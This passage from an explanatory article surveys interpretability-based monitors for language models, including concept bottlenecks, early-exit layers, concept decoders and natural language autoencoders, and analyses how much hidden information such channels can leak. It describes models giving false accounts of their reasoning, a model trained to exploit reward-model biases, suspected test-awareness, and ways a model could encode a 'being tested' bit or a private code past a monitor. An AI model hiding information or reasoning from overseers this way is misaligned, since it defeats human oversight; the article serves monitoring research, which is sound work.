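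h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a sum of vectors for named concepts, each weighted by how active the concept is, û is a similar sum for unnamed concepts, and ε is whatever remains. Guide Labs obtained the 33,732 named concepts by having other models label the training text, and Steerling developed the 101,196 unnamed ones during training. The finished model uses up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token. The score for any output token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these concepts and ε. When a user asked about putting all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

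Guide Labs trained the model on four objectives at once. The first is the usual one, predicting hidden tokens, using h̄. The second rewards the module for detecting the right named concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the module calculates the probability that a concept appears at least once in the passage. If it gives the concept "risk" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, the passage's probability is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.64. The third objective trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the correct named ones, and the fourth penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

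The model could still learn to pack unlabelled information into its named concepts. To discourage this, Guide Labs sometimes replaced the model's own concept predictions with the correct labels during training. It did this every time at first, then half the time, and not at all by the end. In a test on a smaller model, phasing out the replacements too early made the words each concept promoted match its name much less closely. Another language model rated the match at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the replacements continued.

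### The leftover path

The remainder ε is h − k̂ − û, so h̄ always equals h. The module labels the vector without narrowing it, and when Steerling runs, its output layer receives exactly the vector it would have received without the module.

Guide Labs discouraged the model from relying on ε by randomly deleting some of it during training. Named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6 per cent of the output scores, measured by the size of their contributions. Because that figure combines the two, it doesn't show how much of the output comes from concepts a person can read.

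Removing ε would make the bottleneck real. When Guide Labs trained a smaller model without it, the model scored about 31 per cent instead of 36 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over guessing. Its text predictions were also worse throughout training, and Guide Labs kept ε.

An earlier paper from the company, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), was more optimistic. It described a version without ε and reported that models with and without the module performed almost equally well. It called interpretability a "fixed tax" that doesn't grow with the model. The two results are hard to reconcile. The later test may have shown a larger loss without ε because Guide Labs had compressed the unnamed concepts to save memory, so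 û could vary in only 256 of the vector's 2,304 dimensions.

Steerling averages 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, against 48.2 for Llama 2 7B, 60.0 for Llama 3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. Guide Labs points out that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. They also had different training data and aren't diffusion models, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect on performance. Guide Labs' matched runs are a better test, and they show a small performance penalty that stays about the same as compute increases. But the models in those runs kept ε, so the penalty comes only from labelling the final vector. Forcing everything through the labels would lower performance more, and the HellaSwag result is the best available indication of how much.

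### What happens before the last layer

Even without ε, the module would constrain only the final step. The 32 layers below it can compute anything an ordinary transformer of that size can, and attention moves their results between positions without passing them through the concepts. If Steerling multiplied 17 by 24, the module might show that concepts related to arithmetic made "408" more likely, but the layers below would already have done the multiplication.

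The module therefore mostly explains the choice of a token that the monitor is about to see anyway. Guide Labs states that its guarantee covers particular questions about the output and doesn't make the whole model understandable. It also describes its concepts as mostly topics. A topic such as "Risk and Danger" would be active whether the model was warning a user about a risk or planning to create one.

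### Stopping the computation early

Another way to constrain a model is to give it fewer layers in which to reason silently. A small model with long written reasoning would have fewer layers, but *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* argues that training one to match a larger model would take far more compute. It proposes keeping the large model and letting it stop at an earlier layer on easy tokens, which leaves less spare computation for preparing things the model hasn't written down.

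The researchers added a small classifier at every fifth layer that gives the probability of stopping there. If the model stops at layer 20, later layers add nothing to the residual stream, and the model uses the unembedding to choose a token from the layer-20 vector. In the first stage of training, the model learns to stop where its prediction is already close to the one it would make after the last layer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers and for using fewer layers.

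The researchers had finished only the first stage. They tested it on a 28-layer reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 50 school maths problems, and had GPT-5 grade the coherence of the output.

| Setting | Tokens that stopped early | Layers saved on average | Coherence (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 8.9 |
| Most cautious | 37% | 4.6% | 8.5 |
| Standard | 47% | 6.4% | 7.5 |
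| Most aggressive | 59% | 22.4% | 1.1 |

The standard setting saved fewer than two layers per token, which is unlikely to push much reasoning into the text. The most aggressive setting saved about six and made the output almost incoherent. Reinforcement learning might improve this trade-off, but these results don't yet show that the model writes out any reasoning it previously did internally.

The design also leaves the model's opaque serial depth unchanged, because the model can still use all 28 layers when needed. Only the average depth falls, so a hidden calculation that needs full depth at a few tokens would still be possible. The researchers also worry that the model might write filler that resembles reasoning to gain more computing time. They plan to test this by changing the written steps and seeing whether the answer changes.

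### A list of concepts for the monitor

Monitors with a bottleneck avoid these drawbacks because they don't change the model. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, describes one built to answer questions about Llama-3.1-8B. An encoder takes the model's activations at layer 15 and reduces each token's vector to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, a lightly modified copy of Llama, receives only those concepts and a question in English, such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?"

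The encoder never receives the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions. Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text, with the decoder predicting the next words from the concepts. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about a user. A separate automated process wrote a description of each concept from the texts that activated it most strongly.

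In one test, Huang and colleagues asked Llama for prime numbers it couldn't give unaided, such as the 9,950th, and gave it a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer. When they then asked how it had found the number, Llama tended to describe a clever method it hadn't used. The decoder was much better at revealing the shortcut, but it did best when the researchers removed the bottleneck and gave it the full activations.

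They also tested whether the decoder could recognise that a disguised prompt was about to make Llama give dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder succeeded 50 per cent of the time, and every other method less than 30 per cent. With a more complicated disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the activations contained information that was missing from the 16 concepts.

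In return, the bottleneck makes it possible to check the decoder's answers. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually said it was concerned for the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept related to legal responsibility was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. This is weaker support for the decoder's answers than it seems, because the concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events, so it may be active in a great many texts.

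A second case is more convincing because there is causal evidence as well as a matching label. Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder sometimes attributed the mistake to dates. Concepts related to dates were active in more than 90 per cent of these cases. In 2024, Meng and colleagues, including Huang and Choi, had already found that suppressing Llama's date neurons corrects the mistake.

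### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder gives a monitor sentences instead of a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made two copies of the Claude model they wanted to study. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second reads the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

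‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. The 20 to 40 per cent they missed is still in the model and can affect its behaviour.

The descriptions have been useful in audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

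In a more systematic test, AI agents investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward system. Agents with the autoencoder could identify this hidden aim without access to the training data, while a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. But the result depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. When that layer was two thirds of the way through the model, the autoencoder's text mentioned individual biases but never the reward system behind them. An auditor who didn't already know the hidden aim would have had no obvious way to choose the right layer.

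The descriptions also contain many false claims, and further training didn't reduce them. Given a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. A monitor would rely on the descriptions for claims about what the model is thinking, which can't be checked that way. The first copy is a full language model, so it might also infer plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. Editing the descriptions gives some causal evidence. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme and fed the difference back into Claude,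 the rhyme changed about half the time.

The method takes too much computation to use on more than selected passages. Describing every token of a 100,000-token task at one layer would require generating about 50 million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything over about 10,000 tokens impractical. When they looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, they applied the method to only 50 tokens from each transcript. In the blackmail scenario, this sample missed suspicions that Claude had written down elsewhere in its response.

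### Leakage

All of these channels depend on their labels being complete. Leakage occurs when a channel carries information that its labels don't describe. In Parisini and colleagues' example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover. If the model can infer this from the biopsy, training may teach it to encode it in the number it gives for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly erase the hidden information.

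Their main measure compares how much the predicted concept ĉ and its true value c each reveal about the answer y:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

I is mutual information and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the true grade removes 20 per cent of the uncertainty about the right treatment, but the model's figure for the grade removes 35 per cent. The leakage is then 0.15, and the extra 15 per cent must come from something other than the grade.

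Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that predicted the concepts with 99.3 and 99.5 per cent accuracy and the answers with 99.0 and 99.1 per cent. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should have helped. The first model did as well as the true concepts allowed, but the second fell 30 percentage points short because it had been relying on extra information in the predicted concepts. On another data set, two models that had both scored 100 per cent differed by 67 points after the replacement.

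*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores for four designs, each trained once. The standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two designs with richer representations of each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer directly from the image. For this reason, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts a side path as a form of leakage, which would also apply to Steerling's ε.

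These are mostly small image classifiers, and a language model can leak much more information. Suppose a channel selects 32 concepts from a list of 100,000. There are 100,000! / (32! × 99,968!) possible selections, or about 2^414, so the selection can carry about 414 bits. If the channel also records each concept's strength as an 8-bit number, that adds 32 × 8 = 256 bits, as much as 15 tokens of text. Some of this added information may be easy to interpret, since a text can be more or less about gardening, but no label explains the difference between a strength of 181 and one of 182.

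Steerling's choice of which 32 named concepts to use could carry at most about 364 bits. Its choice of 128 unnamed concepts could carry at most about 1,412 bits, nearly four times as much. The model may use only a small part of this capacity, but a monitor can't tell how much from the labels alone.

Text can also carry hidden information. The autoencoder's two copies could have developed a private code, since training rewarded them only for accurate reconstruction. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. Rewording the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

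### Would a narrower channel help?

Rounding every strength to on or off would remove the 256 unexplained bits. Parisini and colleagues found essentially no leakage in models that do this, but the two parts of those models were also trained separately, so the first part never learns what would help the second. With joint training, a model could still use its choice of concepts as a code, for example by switching on "gardening" whenever it detected signs of a test. Guide Labs decided against fully separate training because a model trained to work only from correct labels would be unprepared to use its own predictions.

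Closing a leak also removes the information it carried. The cancer model would give worse advice if it could no longer take the spread of the disease into account. Adding the missing concept would fix that, but a language model is missing a very large number of concepts, which is why Steerling has three unnamed concepts for every named one.

Narrowing the channel in a monitor doesn't reduce the monitored model's ability, but it can make the monitor miss more. Huang and colleagues' decoder recognised more of the disguised requests when they gave it 32 concepts instead of 16, even though they had trained it on 16. With 64, performance could fall because the input was too unlike its training. The best width for a monitor is probably the widest one whose contents someone can still check.

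Narrowing the channel can't rule out short messages either. One bit is enough to carry the fact that a model is being tested to its later computation, and any useful channel can carry one bit. A tight limit makes it harder to pass along a detailed plan, but only if the plan has to go through the channel.

A designer who wanted to limit silent planning would therefore have to put labelled bottlenecks between the layers and make attention read from them too. In an 80-layer model with a bottleneck after every 20 layers, no unlabelled calculation could run for more than 20 layers. Even this wouldn't reduce the model's depth under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, because a channel doesn't count as readable under that rule if training sends gradients back through it. The model would probably also lose more ability than in Guide Labs' test, where a single bottleneck after the last layer caused a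 lasting drop, even with unnamed concepts to cover what the named ones missed.
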